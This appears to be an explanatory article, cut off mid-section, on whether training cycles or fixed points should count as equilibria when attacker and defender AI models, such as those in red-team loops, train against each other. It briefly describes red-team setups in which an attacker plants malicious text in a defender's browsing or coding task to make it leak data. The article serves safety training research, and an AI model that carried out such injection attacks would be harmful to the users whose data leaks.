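# Stable cycles or fixed points: what should count as equilibrium when two different AI agents train against each other

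## Games, learning rules and the ways learning can end

Developers sometimes train two AI models against each other. In a generative adversarial network, a generator produces artificial images while a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. In automated red teaming, an attacker model searches for inputs that make a defender model misbehave, and the defender learns to resist them. Whatever one side learns changes the other side's task.

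Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, treats such a contest as a game and looks for its equilibrium, which is loosely a state where nothing drives further change. The standard version is the Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing alone. Learning may never reach such a pair. The attacker finds a trick, the defender learns to block it but neglects an older one, the attacker returns to the older trick, and the cycle repeats. Some evolutionary game theorists accept a stable oscillation as an equilibrium in its own right, and some computer scientists treat the long-run behaviour of learning, including cycles, as the meaning of the game. Others count only fixed points, or the average over the cycle.

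### How two models train against each other

In self-play, a model learns by playing against copies of itself, or against other models that are learning at the same time. A red-team loop is self-play in which one model attacks and the other defends. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a large one at OpenAI. Each round starts with an ordinary task for the defender, such as browsing or coding, and a place in that task where outside text will enter. The attacker receives a goal, such as making the defender leak private data. It writes text for that place, tries drafts on the defender and submits one. The defender then works through the task with the malicious text in it. Automatic checks score the result, and reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely, updates both models. Other loops train the models in turns, as in *Learning to Attack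 and Defend* (2026), where the defender stays frozen while the attacker learns.

Such contests are asymmetric in up to three ways. The strategies differ, since the attacker writes traps and the defender does tasks. The rewards may also differ by more than their sign. Wallace and colleagues call their rewards "typically asymmetric" because they depend on both whether the attack succeeded and whether the defender finished its task, so a failed attack that still keeps the defender from finishing can earn neither side a reward. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, the defender also earns reward for answering harmless requests, because otherwise it could do well by refusing everything. Finally, the agents' abilities differ. In one of OpenAI's experiments, the attacker started from an internal "helpful-only" model and the defender from a smaller model of the GPT-5 series, and the attacker could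 query the defender repeatedly before committing to an attack.

The difference in strategies is the most important one for the mathematics because it makes the contest a two-population game (also called a bimatrix game), in which each role has its own strategies and its payoffs depend only on the other role's choice. A game can have this form even when one model plays both roles. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses a single language model to write attacks and then answer them. The roles are still distinct, but there are not two separate learners, because every update for one role also changes the other.

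### The smallest attack-and-defence game

In matching pennies, two people each show one side of a coin. One wins if the sides match and the other wins if they differ. The same game can model a simple security problem in which an attacker can hide a malicious instruction in an email or a web page, and a defender can screen only one of the two. The table gives the defender's payoff first.

| | Attack by email | Attack by web page |
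| --- | --- | --- |
| Screen email | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |
| Screen web pages | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |

The payoffs in each cell add up to zero, which makes this a zero-sum game. A player who always makes the same choice uses a pure strategy, and one who chooses at random with fixed probabilities uses a mixed strategy. Let x be the probability that the defender screens email and y the probability that the attacker uses email. The defender's expected payoff is (2x − 1)(2y − 1), and the attacker's is the negative of that.

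A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies, possibly mixed, from which neither player gains by changing alone. No pair of pure strategies qualifies here, because the loser could always gain by switching. The only equilibrium is x = y = ½. Against an opponent who mixes evenly, every strategy earns exactly zero, so a player who moves away from the equilibrium alone neither gains nor loses.

Zero-sum games also have a value, the payoff that the first player can guarantee against any opponent. In matching pennies, it is zero. *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) defines the exploitability of a strategy as the gap between the value of the game and the worst payoff the strategy can receive. For the defender, this is |2x − 1|. A defender who screens email 80 percent of the time loses an average of 0.6 per round to an attacker who knows this and always uses web pages.

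Exact exploitability is infeasible to compute in large games. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) gives the example of heads-up no-limit poker, which has roughly 10^160 decision points. The practical alternative is to estimate exploitability by freezing a trained model and training a new opponent against it. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses that opponent's success rate as the estimate. Such an estimate is a lower bound, since a better opponent might exploit the model more.

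Evolutionary biology has a stricter notion of equilibrium than Nash's. An evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) is one that no rare alternative can invade once a population has adopted it. John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced it for a single population whose members meet one another. *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sigmund, 2003) states two conditions for an ESS. First, no mutant may do better against the resident strategy than the resident does against itself. Second, if a mutant does equally well against the resident, the resident must do better against the mutant than the mutant does against itself.

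The tie-breaking condition cannot rule out mutants in a two-population game, because a mutant defender never meets another defender. At x = y = ½, a defender who always screens email scores the same as every other defender, so selection does not remove it. Matching pennies therefore has a Nash equilibrium but no ESS. *Evolutionary dynamics for bimatrix games* (Hofbauer, 1996) cites Reinhard Selten's more general result that two-population games cannot have a mixed ESS.

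### Matching pennies under the replicator equations

None of these definitions covers how players arrive at their strategies. That requires a learning rule. The most studied is the replicator dynamics, in which a strategy's share grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average. The share can be the fraction of a biological population that uses the strategy or the probability that a single learner chooses it. *Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) explains that, for a single learner, the rule is the continuous-time form of multiplicative weights, a standard algorithm that multiplies each option's weight by a factor that increases with its payoff. Neural networks trained by gradient methods do not follow this rule exactly, so results about it may not fully apply to them.

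Screening email earns the defender 2y − 1 on average, and screening web pages earns 1 − 2y. The difference is 4y − 2. With two options, the excess of the first over the average is (1 − x) times that difference, so its share x changes at the rate x(1 − x)(4y − 2). The same steps for the attacker give the second equation:

x′ = x(1 − x)(4y − 2)

y′ = −y(1 − y)(4x − 2)

Suppose the defender screens email and web pages equally (x = 0.5) and the attacker favours email (y = 0.8). Then x′ is positive, so the defender shifts towards email. Once x passes 0.5, y′ turns negative and the attacker shifts towards web pages. When y falls below 0.5, the defender also shifts towards web pages. Once x falls below 0.5, the attacker shifts back towards email, and the same sequence begins again.

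It starts again from exactly the same place. To see why, take the quantity V = x(1 − x)y(1 − y). Its logarithm changes at the rate

(1 − 2x)(4y − 2) − (1 − 2y)(4x − 2) = 0,

so V never changes. V is largest, at 1/16, when both probabilities are one half, and it falls to zero at the edges of the square of possible states. In between, the states that share a value of V form an oval around the centre. A path has to stay on its oval, and since no oval contains a point where motion stops, the path goes all the way round and closes. This is true of every path on which both players use both options, except the one that starts at the centre and stays there. The path in the example has V = 0.04, and on it each probability swings between 0.2 and 0.8 for ever.

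Hofbauer gives a constant of this kind for every two-population game with two strategies per role. One of his examples, Richard Dawkins's "battle of the sexes" model of courtship, has the same closed loops. Ruiz-Serra, Ay and Harré (2026), in *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games*, note that the time per loop grows without bound towards the edges, where a strategy close to extinction takes a long time to recover.

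### Four ways learning can end

A fixed point is a state that the learning rule leaves unchanged, and an attracting fixed point is one that nearby paths approach. The centre of matching pennies is a fixed point, but it does not attract. A small change to the rule is enough to make it do so. Give each player a slight bonus for keeping both options open, which machine-learning researchers call entropy regularisation:

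x′ = x(1 − x)[4y − 2 − ε ln(x/(1 − x))]

y′ = −y(1 − y)[4x − 2 + ε ln(y/(1 − y))]

For any positive ε, V now rises everywhere except at the centre, so the path spirals inward across the ovals. With a negative ε, it spirals outward. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that, in general, an arbitrarily small change in the equations can turn all the closed loops into spirals. Changes in the payoffs alone do not have this effect. The same contrast appears in larger games. In the rock-paper-scissors experiment of *GARIP* (2026), plain gradient ascent in self-play orbits near the boundary, while a version that pulls each player towards a running average of its play spirals into the Nash equilibrium.

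The unmodified game gives a neutral cycle, one of a continuous family of closed orbits. If a disturbance moves the attacker from y = 0.8 to y = 0.9 while x is 0.5, V drops from 0.04 to 0.0225 and the swings widen to between 0.1 and 0.9. They stay that wide because the learning rule doesn't return the agents to the earlier orbit.

An attracting cycle draws nearby paths back to it. Mathematicians call it a stable limit cycle when it is an isolated periodic orbit. Replacing the constant ε with k(0.04 − V), for some positive k, gives an example. This term is positive outside the loop V = 0.04, where it pushes paths inward, negative inside the loop, where it pushes them outward, and zero on the loop. Every path that starts off the centre, with both players using both options, therefore approaches the loop. The rule is contrived, since each player would have to know the other's probabilities to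 apply it. In a less contrived case, *Coupled Replicator Equations* models pairs of reinforcement learners and finds that limit cycles can appear when the learners gradually forget past rewards. *Periodic Orbit can be Evolutionarily Stable* (2021) describes a single population drawn into alternating between two states. Some theorists have defined oscillating equilibria for this kind of case. Whether a game between two separate learners has an attracting cycle depends heavily on the learning rule.

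The remaining outcome is motion that never repeats. With two strategies per role, play moves on a square, where smooth motion cannot be chaotic because paths cannot cross. Three strategies per role give four dimensions, where chaos is possible. *Coupled Replicator Equations* reports it in zero-sum rock-paper-scissors between two learners with perfect memory. Mertikopoulos and colleagues prove a weaker result that covers a whole family of learning rules and any two-player zero-sum game whose equilibrium uses every strategy. Almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often, though it need not hit that point exactly. Hofbauer and Sigmund describe a simpler kind of non-repeating path, in a one-population rock-paper-scissors game with losses larger than wins. The mixture spirals outward towards a circuit of pure strategies and never completes the same lap twice.

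The phrase "stable cycle" can mean either a neutral cycle or an attracting one. In the usual definition, which Hofbauer and Sigmund give for rest points and extend to larger sets, a cycle is stable if paths that start close enough to it stay close, even if they only stay close and never converge. It is attracting if nearby paths converge to it, and asymptotically stable if it is both stable and attracting. Every loop in matching pennies is stable but not attracting, because a small push moves play to a neighbouring loop, where it stays.

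The width of a neutral cycle depends on where training started and on every disturbance since, so two runs of the same procedure can end up with quite different swings. The game and the learning rule together determine the width of an attracting cycle, and runs that start anywhere near the cycle end up on it. The case for treating a stable cycle as an equilibrium is therefore much stronger if the cycle attracts.

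### What an equilibrium is for

An equilibrium can be meant to predict where training goes, to describe a state in which no player gains by deviating, or to certify the result. People seldom separate these uses because Nash equilibrium often serves all three. Mertikopoulos and colleagues call it the "standard game-theoretic prediction" for zero-sum games, although its definition concerns only deviations. A set of results known as the folk theorem of evolutionary game theory connects the prediction to the definition. One of them is that if a replicator path that starts with every strategy in use converges to a point, that point is a Nash equilibrium. In a zero-sum game, each player's part of a Nash equilibrium also has zero exploitability, so the equilibrium provides a certificate as well.

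The same strategies can serve all these purposes only if learning converges to them. In matching pennies, neither player can gain by deviating from the even mixture, and its exploitability is zero, but learning that starts anywhere else never gets there. The loop through 0.2 and 0.8 describes where learning goes, at least for a known starting point. However, at every moment on the loop at least one player would gain by changing strategy, and the defender's exploitability varies between 0 and 0.6 on each lap. Hofbauer and Sigmund conclude from examples of non-convergence that a static view based on equilibria cannot always account for long-term behaviour. Their conclusion counts against using Nash equilibrium to forecast learning, but not against its no-deviation property or its use as a certificate of zero exploitability.

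For red-team training, Liu and colleagues prove that if their attacker and defender converge to a Nash equilibrium, the defender's response to every prompt is safe according to the reward model. They add that reaching an exact equilibrium is difficult in practice. The guarantee applies only at the equilibrium, so it does not cover a defender taken from training that cycles around it.

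## The case for keeping fixed points as the standard

If a guarantee no longer holds when training cycles, one response is to stop the cycling rather than redefine equilibrium. The case for this is that an equilibrium between attacker and defender provides a guarantee worth having, and that much of the cycling comes from the update rule, which developers can change.

### What an equilibrium would guarantee

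In the game that Liu and colleagues analyse, the attacker sends a prompt, the defender answers it, and a reward model scores the exchange from −1 to 1. An unsafe answer scores −1 and a safe one at least 0. The defender maximises the score and the attacker minimises it. The paper's safety guarantee at equilibrium also covers prompts the attacker never sends.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose some prompt draws an unsafe answer at equilibrium. The attacker could send that prompt every time and keep the score at −1. An equilibrium attacker does at least as well as that, so the equilibrium score must also be −1. But the defender could gain by switching to refusing everything, which never scores below 0, so the pair is not an equilibrium.

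This needs an attacker that can send any prompt, a refusal that is always available and never scores below 0, and exactly opposed rewards.

The argument still works if the equilibrium is only approximate. If neither side can gain more than ε by deviating, the score is at least −ε, because otherwise the defender could gain more than ε by refusing everything. Switching to any single prompt can lower the score by at most ε, so every prompt has an expected score of at least −2ε. For a defender that gives one fixed answer to each prompt, any ε below ½ rules out unsafe answers. Confirming that ε is that small is hard because it requires a search over all prompts.

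Language models usually sample their answers, and in that case the theorem covers only the average score on each prompt. Suppose the attacker always sends one plainly harmful request, which the defender refuses for a score of 0. On another prompt, the defender would give an excellent answer (+1) 70 percent of the time and a harmful one (−1) 30 percent of the time. The average there is 0.4, so the attacker has no reason to switch to that prompt. The defender has no reason to improve its answer either, because the attacker never sends that prompt. The two agents are therefore at a Nash equilibrium even though the defender would sometimes answer the second prompt harmfully.

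*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) closes the gap with a stricter notion, the subgame perfect equilibrium. The defender must give a best response to every prompt, including those the attacker doesn't use, and the attacker must do as well as it can against that defender. A best response puts probability only on the highest-scoring answers. If every prompt has a refusal or other fallback that scores at least 0, the highest-scoring answers also score at least 0, so every answer the defender might sample is safe.

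The guarantee in their proof depends only on the defender being optimal on every prompt, not on any property of the attacker. Training uses the attacker to find the prompts where the defender isn't optimal.

Neither theorem shows that training converges. Wen and colleagues call the exact equilibrium "generally intractable" for large language models and approximate it by training the two models alternately.

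The theorem of Liu and colleagues also doesn't quite cover the game they train on, which adds rewards for following a format and for keeping the intent of the original request. They treat these rewards as constraints on the allowed policies, add a constraint that the defender must not refuse harmless requests, and hold that the theorem applies unchanged. But the proof relies on a defender that refuses everything, which the last constraint forbids. Replacing it with a defender that refuses harmful prompts and answers harmless ones safely would repair the proof, provided the constraints allow one.

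### One game, three update rules

The evidence that cycling can come from the update rule starts with a very small game. One player picks a number x to make f(x, y) = xy small, and the other picks y to make it large. This is matching pennies with two changes. The payoff in matching pennies is 4xy when x and y are the players' probabilities minus one half, but here x and y can be any numbers, and the first player minimises the payoff instead of maximising it. *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (Gidel, Berard and colleagues, 2018) uses the game as a toy version of a generator and a discriminator. The game's only fixed point, and its only Nash equilibrium, is x = y = 0.

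The slope of f in x is y, and its slope in y is x. Gradient training with step size η therefore moves x down by ηy and y up by ηx. If both players move at once,

new x = x − ηy

new y = y + ηx

Squaring both lines and adding them gives (1 + η²)(x² + y²), because the cross terms −2ηxy and +2ηxy cancel. With η = 0.1, the squared distance from the fixed point grows by a factor of 1.01 per step, and the distance itself by √1.01, or about 1.005. The distance grows because each step is a straight line tangent to a circle around the fixed point, so it always ends outside that circle.

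Now let the players take turns, so that y responds to the x that the other player has just chosen:

new x = x − ηy

new y = y + η(new x) = (1 − η²)y + ηx

Substituting these into x² − ηxy + y² gives the same expression in the old x and y, so this quantity never changes. States with the same value form a nearly circular ellipse, and the path stays on its ellipse. At η = 0.1, the ellipse's farthest point from the centre is about 5 percent farther away than its nearest.

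The extragradient method has both players take a trial step, read the slopes at the trial point, and then move from where they originally stood using those slopes. The trial point is (x − ηy, y + ηx), so

new x = x − η(y + ηx) = (1 − η²)x − ηy

new y = y + η(x − ηy) = (1 − η²)y + ηx

Squaring and adding shows that each step multiplies the squared distance by (1 − η²)² + η² = 1 − η² + η⁴. At η = 0.1 this is 0.9901, so each step multiplies the distance by about 0.995.

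The trial step has full length, although papers often label the trial point "t + ½", which suggests half a step. With a half-length trial step, the factor on the squared distance would be 1 + η⁴/4, so the path would still move slowly outward.

| Update rule | Eigenvalues at η = 0.1 | Modulus | Distance after 1,000 steps, from (1, 0) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simultaneous | 1 ± 0.1i | 1.005 | about 145 |
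| Alternating | 0.995 ± 0.0999i | 1 | between 0.97 and 1.03 |
| Extragradient | 0.99 ± 0.1i | 0.995 | about 0.007 |

The eigenvalues in the table come from a general test of whether a fixed point is stable. Close to the point, each update multiplies the displacement from it by a matrix, the Jacobian, whose entries are the partial derivatives of the update. A complex pair of eigenvalues means that the displacement rotates, and their modulus (distance from zero in the complex plane) is the factor by which it grows or shrinks at each step. *Stability and Convergence of Optimistic Exponential Weights with Asymmetric Step Sizes* (Hadiji and Sachs, 2026) gives the version of the test for learning in games. The fixed point is asymptotically stable if every modulus is below 1 and unstable if any modulus exceeds 1. If the largest is exactly 1, the test is inconclusive.

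For simultaneous steps, the eigenvalues are 1 ± iη, with modulus √(1 + η²), so the fixed point is unstable. For extragradient steps, they are 1 − η² ± iη, which lie inside the unit circle for any η below 1, so the fixed point is asymptotically stable. For alternating steps, the eigenvalues are complex conjugates whose product is 1, so each has modulus 1. The eigenvalue test is inconclusive in that case, but the conserved quantity shows that the fixed point is stable but not attracting.

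In continuous time, the same test applies to the real parts of the eigenvalues, with zero as the threshold. At the centre of matching pennies, the replicator equations have eigenvalues ±i, so the test is again inconclusive. The entropy bonus from the previous section changes the eigenvalues to −ε ± i, so the centre attracts for any positive ε.

So the same game with the same equilibrium can send training outward, around or inward, depending on the update rule. Someone who favours cycles can fairly reply that this difference disappears as η shrinks. Extragradient's inward pull is about η²/2 per step, and covering a given stretch of the path takes about 1/η steps, so the total pull over that stretch shrinks with η. In the limit, all three rules trace the same circles. The game's plain gradients produce a neutral cycle, and extragradient damps it. The example shows that whether a training run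 keeps cycling is partly the developer's choice, but not that the cycle is an illusion.

### Optimistic updates

Extragradient computes two gradients for every update. Optimistic methods get a similar effect from one, by using the change since the last step to predict the next gradient. In the xy game the rule is

new x = x − η(2y − previous y)

new y = y + η(2x − previous x)

At η = 0.1, the largest eigenvalue has modulus 0.995 here too. Gidel and colleagues, who derived the rule differently, call it "extrapolation from the past".

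When strategies are probabilities, the matching algorithm is optimistic exponential weights, which adds the same prediction to multiplicative weights. Research on it focuses on the last iterate, the strategies the players hold at the end of training, rather than their average. Hadiji and Sachs let the two players use different step sizes and find that stability depends on the product of the two. For matching pennies, their results imply that the strategies converge from every start that uses both options if the product is at most 1/6, and that the even mixture is locally stable up to 1/3 and unstable above it. They also find that when the prediction has half weight or less, a mixed equilibrium of a zero-sum game is unstable at every step size, much as a half-length trial step fails in the xy game.

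A fixed point has to be stable to be useful as a standard. Exponential weights never raises an option's share from exactly zero, so every pair of pure strategies is a fixed point, whether or not it is an equilibrium. Hadiji and Sachs prove that the fixed points that are not Nash equilibria are all unstable. For example, one fixed point has the defender always screening email and the attacker always using it. If the attacker moves a tiny share of attacks to web pages, that share grows by about 22 percent per step at a step size of 0.1.

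These results assume that each player knows the exact average payoff of every option. Abe, Sakamoto and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric Perturbation in Solving Bilinear Saddle-Point Optimization*, warn that optimistic methods can stop converging when players must estimate gradients from samples, as they do in reinforcement learning.

Convergence is still possible with sampled rewards, but it is slow. In *The Harder Path*, Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025) prove that when separate learners in a zero-sum game see only their own rewards, the exploitability of the last iterate cannot reliably shrink faster than T^(−1/4) over T rounds, while averages achieve T^(−1/2). Ignoring constants, reaching an exploitability of 0.01 takes about 10,000 rounds for an average and 100 million for a last iterate. When an opponent is close to its equilibrium mixture, all of a player's options yield nearly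 the same expected reward, which leaves the player little signal to learn from. The faster rate is possible again if the players can see each other's moves. A developer who trains both models can arrange that, so the bound matters less for red-team loops than for truly separate learners.

### Regularisation towards a reference policy

The other main remedy penalises each player for moving away from a reference policy. The distance is usually measured by the KL divergence, which captures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The entropy bonus in matching pennies is a special case in which the reference policy is an even mix of heads and tails. Developers of language models already use such penalties to stop training from damaging a model's general abilities.

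The penalty can make convergence fast. The 2026 paper *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* studies a game in which a language model learns to write responses that a judge prefers to a competitor's. It shows that, if the step size η is small enough, each update multiplies the divergence from the equilibrium by at most 1 − ηβ, where β is the strength of the penalty.

However, that equilibrium belongs to the penalised game, and the penalty moves it away from the equilibrium of the original game. In matching pennies with ε = 0.1 and both references favouring email 80 percent of the time, the defender settles at screening email about 54 percent of the time, with an exploitability just under 0.08. Holeček and Lisý (2026) describe the general pattern in *NashDreamer*. With a fixed reference, the guarantee extends only to a quantal response equilibrium, in which players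 favour better options without always choosing the best, and some exploitability remains.

Moving the reference removes the bias. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *NashPG*, solve the penalised game, make the solution the new reference, and repeat. They prove that in two-player zero-sum games each round brings the players strictly closer to a Nash equilibrium and that the sequence converges to one. The proof assumes that every round finds the exact solution and, with a KL penalty, that some equilibrium uses every strategy. Their practical algorithm, which trains neural networks by policy gradients, may not meet either condition, and their comparison of methods lists its guarantee as "None". *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) notes a similar mismatch in the board game Stratego, where the convergence proofs do not cover the form of regularised methods that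 plays very well.

Abe and colleagues' neater solution is to penalise only one player. In the example above, this means dropping the attacker's penalty and keeping the defender's. The attacker then stops changing its strategy only if its two options have the same expected payoff, which forces the defender to exactly 50 percent, so the penalty shifts only the attacker's mixture. They prove that this works in any two-player zero-sum game with linear payoffs, as long as the penalty (in their case a squared distance) is below a threshold that depends on the game. The penalised player then converges to an exact equilibrium strategy at a linear rate, meaning that the error shrinks by at least a constant factor per step. The method recovers only that player's strategy, which suits red teaming well because the developer releases only the defender.

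### Games that are not zero-sum

Most of these guarantees need a game that is zero-sum or at least monotone. (In a monotone game, two paths that follow the players' gradients in continuous time never move apart.) Red-team training is often neither. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) argue that safety games should not be zero-sum. If the attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's, the attacker can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which teaches the defender little about real attacks. They instead reward the attacker when the defender complies with harmful requests or deflects harmless ones. Neural networks also have non-convex losses, and Gidel and colleagues point out that a pure equilibrium may then not exist.

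Part of the reply is that the safety guarantee and the convergence guarantee have different requirements. The safety theorem in *MAGIC* requires only a safe fallback and a defender that is optimal on every prompt, and it holds whatever the attacker's rewards are.

The game that Paulus and colleagues set up also has a unique Nash equilibrium, although it is not zero-sum. Each model pays a KL penalty for departing from its reference model. The defender receives the prompt before it answers, so it can be optimized separately for each prompt, and the penalty ensures that each of these problems has a single best solution. The attacker then has a single best reply to that defender. This result assumes that the policies are tables with an independent entry for each prompt, but neural networks don't have this structure.

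In matching pennies, the defender keeps adjusting to the attacker because it has to choose before it sees the attacker's move. When a defender reads the prompt before answering, the best answer to that prompt is the same whatever the attacker's strategy. If training still cycles, a likely cause is that one network has to handle every prompt, so an update that fixes one answer can make another worse.

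The best defender that Paulus and colleagues derive uses the original request and whether it was harmful, as well as the attacker's prompt, but the defender they train sees only the prompt. If the attacker can turn a harmful and a harmless request into the same text, the best answer depends on how often each lies behind it, and the defender is guessing again, as in matching pennies. Paulus and colleagues discourage this by penalising rewrites that change the request's meaning, but many requests have both innocent and harmful uses.

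Convergence results also extend beyond zero-sum games. Hadiji and Sachs study games with two options per player, where one player's incentives may favour matching and the other's mismatching. They show that a mixed equilibrium in such a game is locally stable under optimistic updates with small enough steps, even if the payoffs are not exactly opposed. If both players' incentives favour matching, the mixed equilibrium is unstable at every step size, but the players then have pure equilibria to settle on. Because the stability is local, a run that starts far from the equilibrium is not guaranteed to converge to it.

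In *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games*, Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026) prove that optimistic and extragradient versions of a broad family of learning rules converge globally to a Nash equilibrium in harmonic games. Convergence is at a linear rate, under a mild regularity condition and with exact payoffs. A game is harmonic if, at every combination of pure strategies, the gains and losses from all possible one-player switches cancel out after suitable weighting. Matching pennies is harmonic because in each cell one player would gain 2 by switching and the other would lose 2. It remains harmonic if the defender's stakes are three times the attacker's, though it is then no longer zero-sum. Harmonic games can have many players and need not be monotone. For a subclass built from two-player interactions, the paper also proves that the plain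 versions of these learning rules move away from equilibrium.

That is the pattern of the xy game on a much larger scale, but cancellation at every combination of strategies is hard to achieve, and nobody designs red-team rewards to achieve it. A better update rule can't fix every case either, because in some games no dynamics converge to a Nash equilibrium from every starting point. In those games, we can use equilibrium to judge the defender but not to predict where training will go.

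## The case from evolutionary biology for stable oscillations

Many natural populations never settle into a fixed mix of types. Among side-blotched lizards, the frequencies of different throat colours rise and fall in a rock-paper-scissors pattern, and biologists have recorded similar oscillations in cichlid fish and in competing strains of *E. coli*. Archan Mukhopadhyay and Sagar Chakraborty, physicists at the Indian Institute of Technology Kanpur, argue in *Periodic Orbit can be Evolutionarily Stable* that theorists have been too quick to treat oscillation as temporary or as a defect in the model. Chakraborty and several co-authors have since proposed a series of definitions that extend the evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) to oscillations.

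The evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) is worth extending to oscillations because it links payoffs to dynamics. Anyone can use the payoff table to check whether a strategy is an ESS, without knowing how the population changes. Under the continuous replicator dynamics, a population that starts near an ESS moves towards it. An equally good definition of stable oscillations would use the payoffs to identify oscillations that nearby mutants cannot disrupt.

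### Weighting payoffs by variety

Mukhopadhyay and Chakraborty start with one population, two strategies and separate generations. If x is the share of the first strategy and D(x) is its payoff minus the second strategy's payoff, then

new x = x + x(1 − x)D(x)

The replicator map is a version of the replicator dynamics that moves in discrete steps. It can oscillate with only two strategies because a step can overshoot the equilibrium, whereas the continuous dynamics with two strategies follow a smooth path along a line and cannot turn back.

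One of their examples is the Leader game, in which two players do best by choosing different strategies. When they do, the player who picks the first strategy earns 5 and the other earns 6.5. If both pick the first, each earns 1, and if both pick the second, each earns 0. This gives D(x) = 5 − 10.5x, so the two strategies do equally well at x = 0.476. That mixture is an ESS, because a strategy that becomes more common than it is in the mixture does worse than the other. But the population ends up alternating between x = 0.215 and x = 0.678.

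At 0.215, the first strategy earns 2.74 more than the second. At 0.678, it earns 2.12 less. The two differences do not cancel, which is puzzling for a population that returns to where it began. They do cancel after weighting by

H(x) = 2x(1 − x),

the probability that two randomly chosen members use different strategies. Mukhopadhyay and Chakraborty call H the heterogeneity. It is 0.338 at the first point and 0.437 at the second, and both 0.338 × 2.74 and 0.437 × 2.12 come to about 0.926.

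The weighting follows from the map, in which each generation changes x by half of H(x)D(x). These changes add up to zero over a full cycle, so the weighted payoff differences must also add up to zero. Selection depends on variation, so a payoff advantage changes a nearly uniform population very little.

Mukhopadhyay and Chakraborty treat this balance as the counterpart of a Nash equilibrium and call a sequence that satisfies it a heterogeneity orbit. Any mixture held constant over the cycle earns the same weighted total against it. Such an orbit differs from a Nash equilibrium in two ways. First, a player who could switch strategies between generations would gain in ordinary payoffs every time, earning 2.74 or 2.12 more than the worse strategy, depending on the generation. Second, the payoffs alone do not determine which sequences are orbits. The pair 0.30 and 0.636 also balances, but it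 is not an orbit because the map sends 0.30 to 0.69.

The counterpart of an ESS is the heterogeneity stable orbit. Take a point x̂₁ on an orbit of m steps, start the map at a nearby point x₁, and let it generate x₂, x₃ and so on up to xₘ. Write P(p, q) for the average payoff of mixture p in population q. The orbit is heterogeneity stable if

H(x₁)P(x̂₁, x₁) + … + H(xₘ)P(x̂₁, xₘ) > H(x₁)P(x₁, x₁) + … + H(xₘ)P(x₁, xₘ)

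for every x₁ close enough to x̂₁. The orbit's mixture must therefore earn a larger weighted total than the nearby mixture, with both playing against the populations that the nearby start produces. With m = 1 the weights cancel, and the condition becomes the usual one for an ESS.

The inequality compares payoffs, but it can also be stated purely in terms of the dynamics. Each payoff gap P(x̂₁, x) − P(x₁, x) equals (x̂₁ − x₁)D(x), and H(x)D(x) is twice the change in x. Summing over the lap shows that the inequality is equivalent to the nearby path having moved toward the orbit after one lap.

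Suppose the path starts at a small distance u from the orbit and is at λu one lap later, where a negative λ means that it has crossed to the other side. We call λ the orbit's multiplier. The path heads towards the orbit if λ is below 1, and the orbit attracts if λ lies between −1 and 1. Mukhopadhyay and Chakraborty can therefore prove that every attracting orbit is heterogeneity stable. The converse fails because, when λ is below −1, the path heads towards the orbit but lands farther away on the other side.

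They show this with a second version of the Leader game, where the payoffs for choosing differently are 7.5 and 8. The multipliers below come from the map's slopes at the orbit's two points.

| Payoffs for choosing differently | Orbit | Multiplier | Attracting? | Heterogeneity stable? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 and 6.5 | 0.22, 0.68 | −0.42 | Yes | Yes |
| 7.5 and 8 | 0.12, 0.73 | −1.5 | No | Yes |
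| 7.5 and 8 | 0.36, 0.89 | −6.3 | No | Yes |
| 7.5 and 8 | 0.14, 0.80 | 3.3 | No | No |

Running the comparison over two laps would remove the false positives, because the multiplier would then be λ², which is below 1 only when the orbit attracts. But this would make the definition equivalent to saying that the orbit attracts, and the payoffs would add nothing to it.

Mukhopadhyay and Chakraborty suggest that selection may optimise payoff multiplied by heterogeneity (H) rather than payoff itself. That seems too strong, because H depends on the state of the population and is the same for every individual in it. It therefore changes the weight given to each generation, but not which strategy does better within that generation.

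### Two roles

Dubey, Chakraborty and Chakraborty (2024), in *Oscillatory equilibrium in asymmetric evolutionary games*, extend the idea to two roles, such as hosts and parasites. Members of each role play against members of both roles. This allows evolutionarily stable mixed equilibria, which cannot exist when members play only against the other role. They use Ross Cressman and colleagues' definition of an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS), under which a pair of mixtures, one for each role, is stable if, at every nearby pair of populations, the original mixture outperforms the nearby one in at least one role.

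With two strategies per role, x is the share of the first strategy in role 1 and y its share in role 2. The map is

new x = x + x(1 − x)(a + bx + cy)

new y = y + y(1 − y)(d + rx + sy)

where the six constants come from four payoff matrices. The brackets give the first strategy's payoff advantage in each role. These are the payoffs in the paper's Example 1, where "1 v 2" is the payoff to a player who uses the first strategy against an opponent who uses the second:

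| Encounter | 1 v 1 | 1 v 2 | 2 v 1 | 2 v 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Role 1 against role 1 | 1 | 3.2 | 7 | 0 |
| Role 1 against role 2 | 1 | −0.1 | 1.01 | 0 |
| Role 2 against role 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.01 | 0 |
| Role 2 against role 2 | 1 | 3.2 | 7 | 0 |

Against its own role, the first strategy's advantage in role 1 is 3.2 − 9.2x. Against role 2, it is −0.1 + 0.09y. Adding these, and doing the same for role 2, gives

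new x = x + x(1 − x)(3.1 − 9.2x + 0.09y)

new y = y + y(1 − y)(3.3 − 0.11x − 9.2y)

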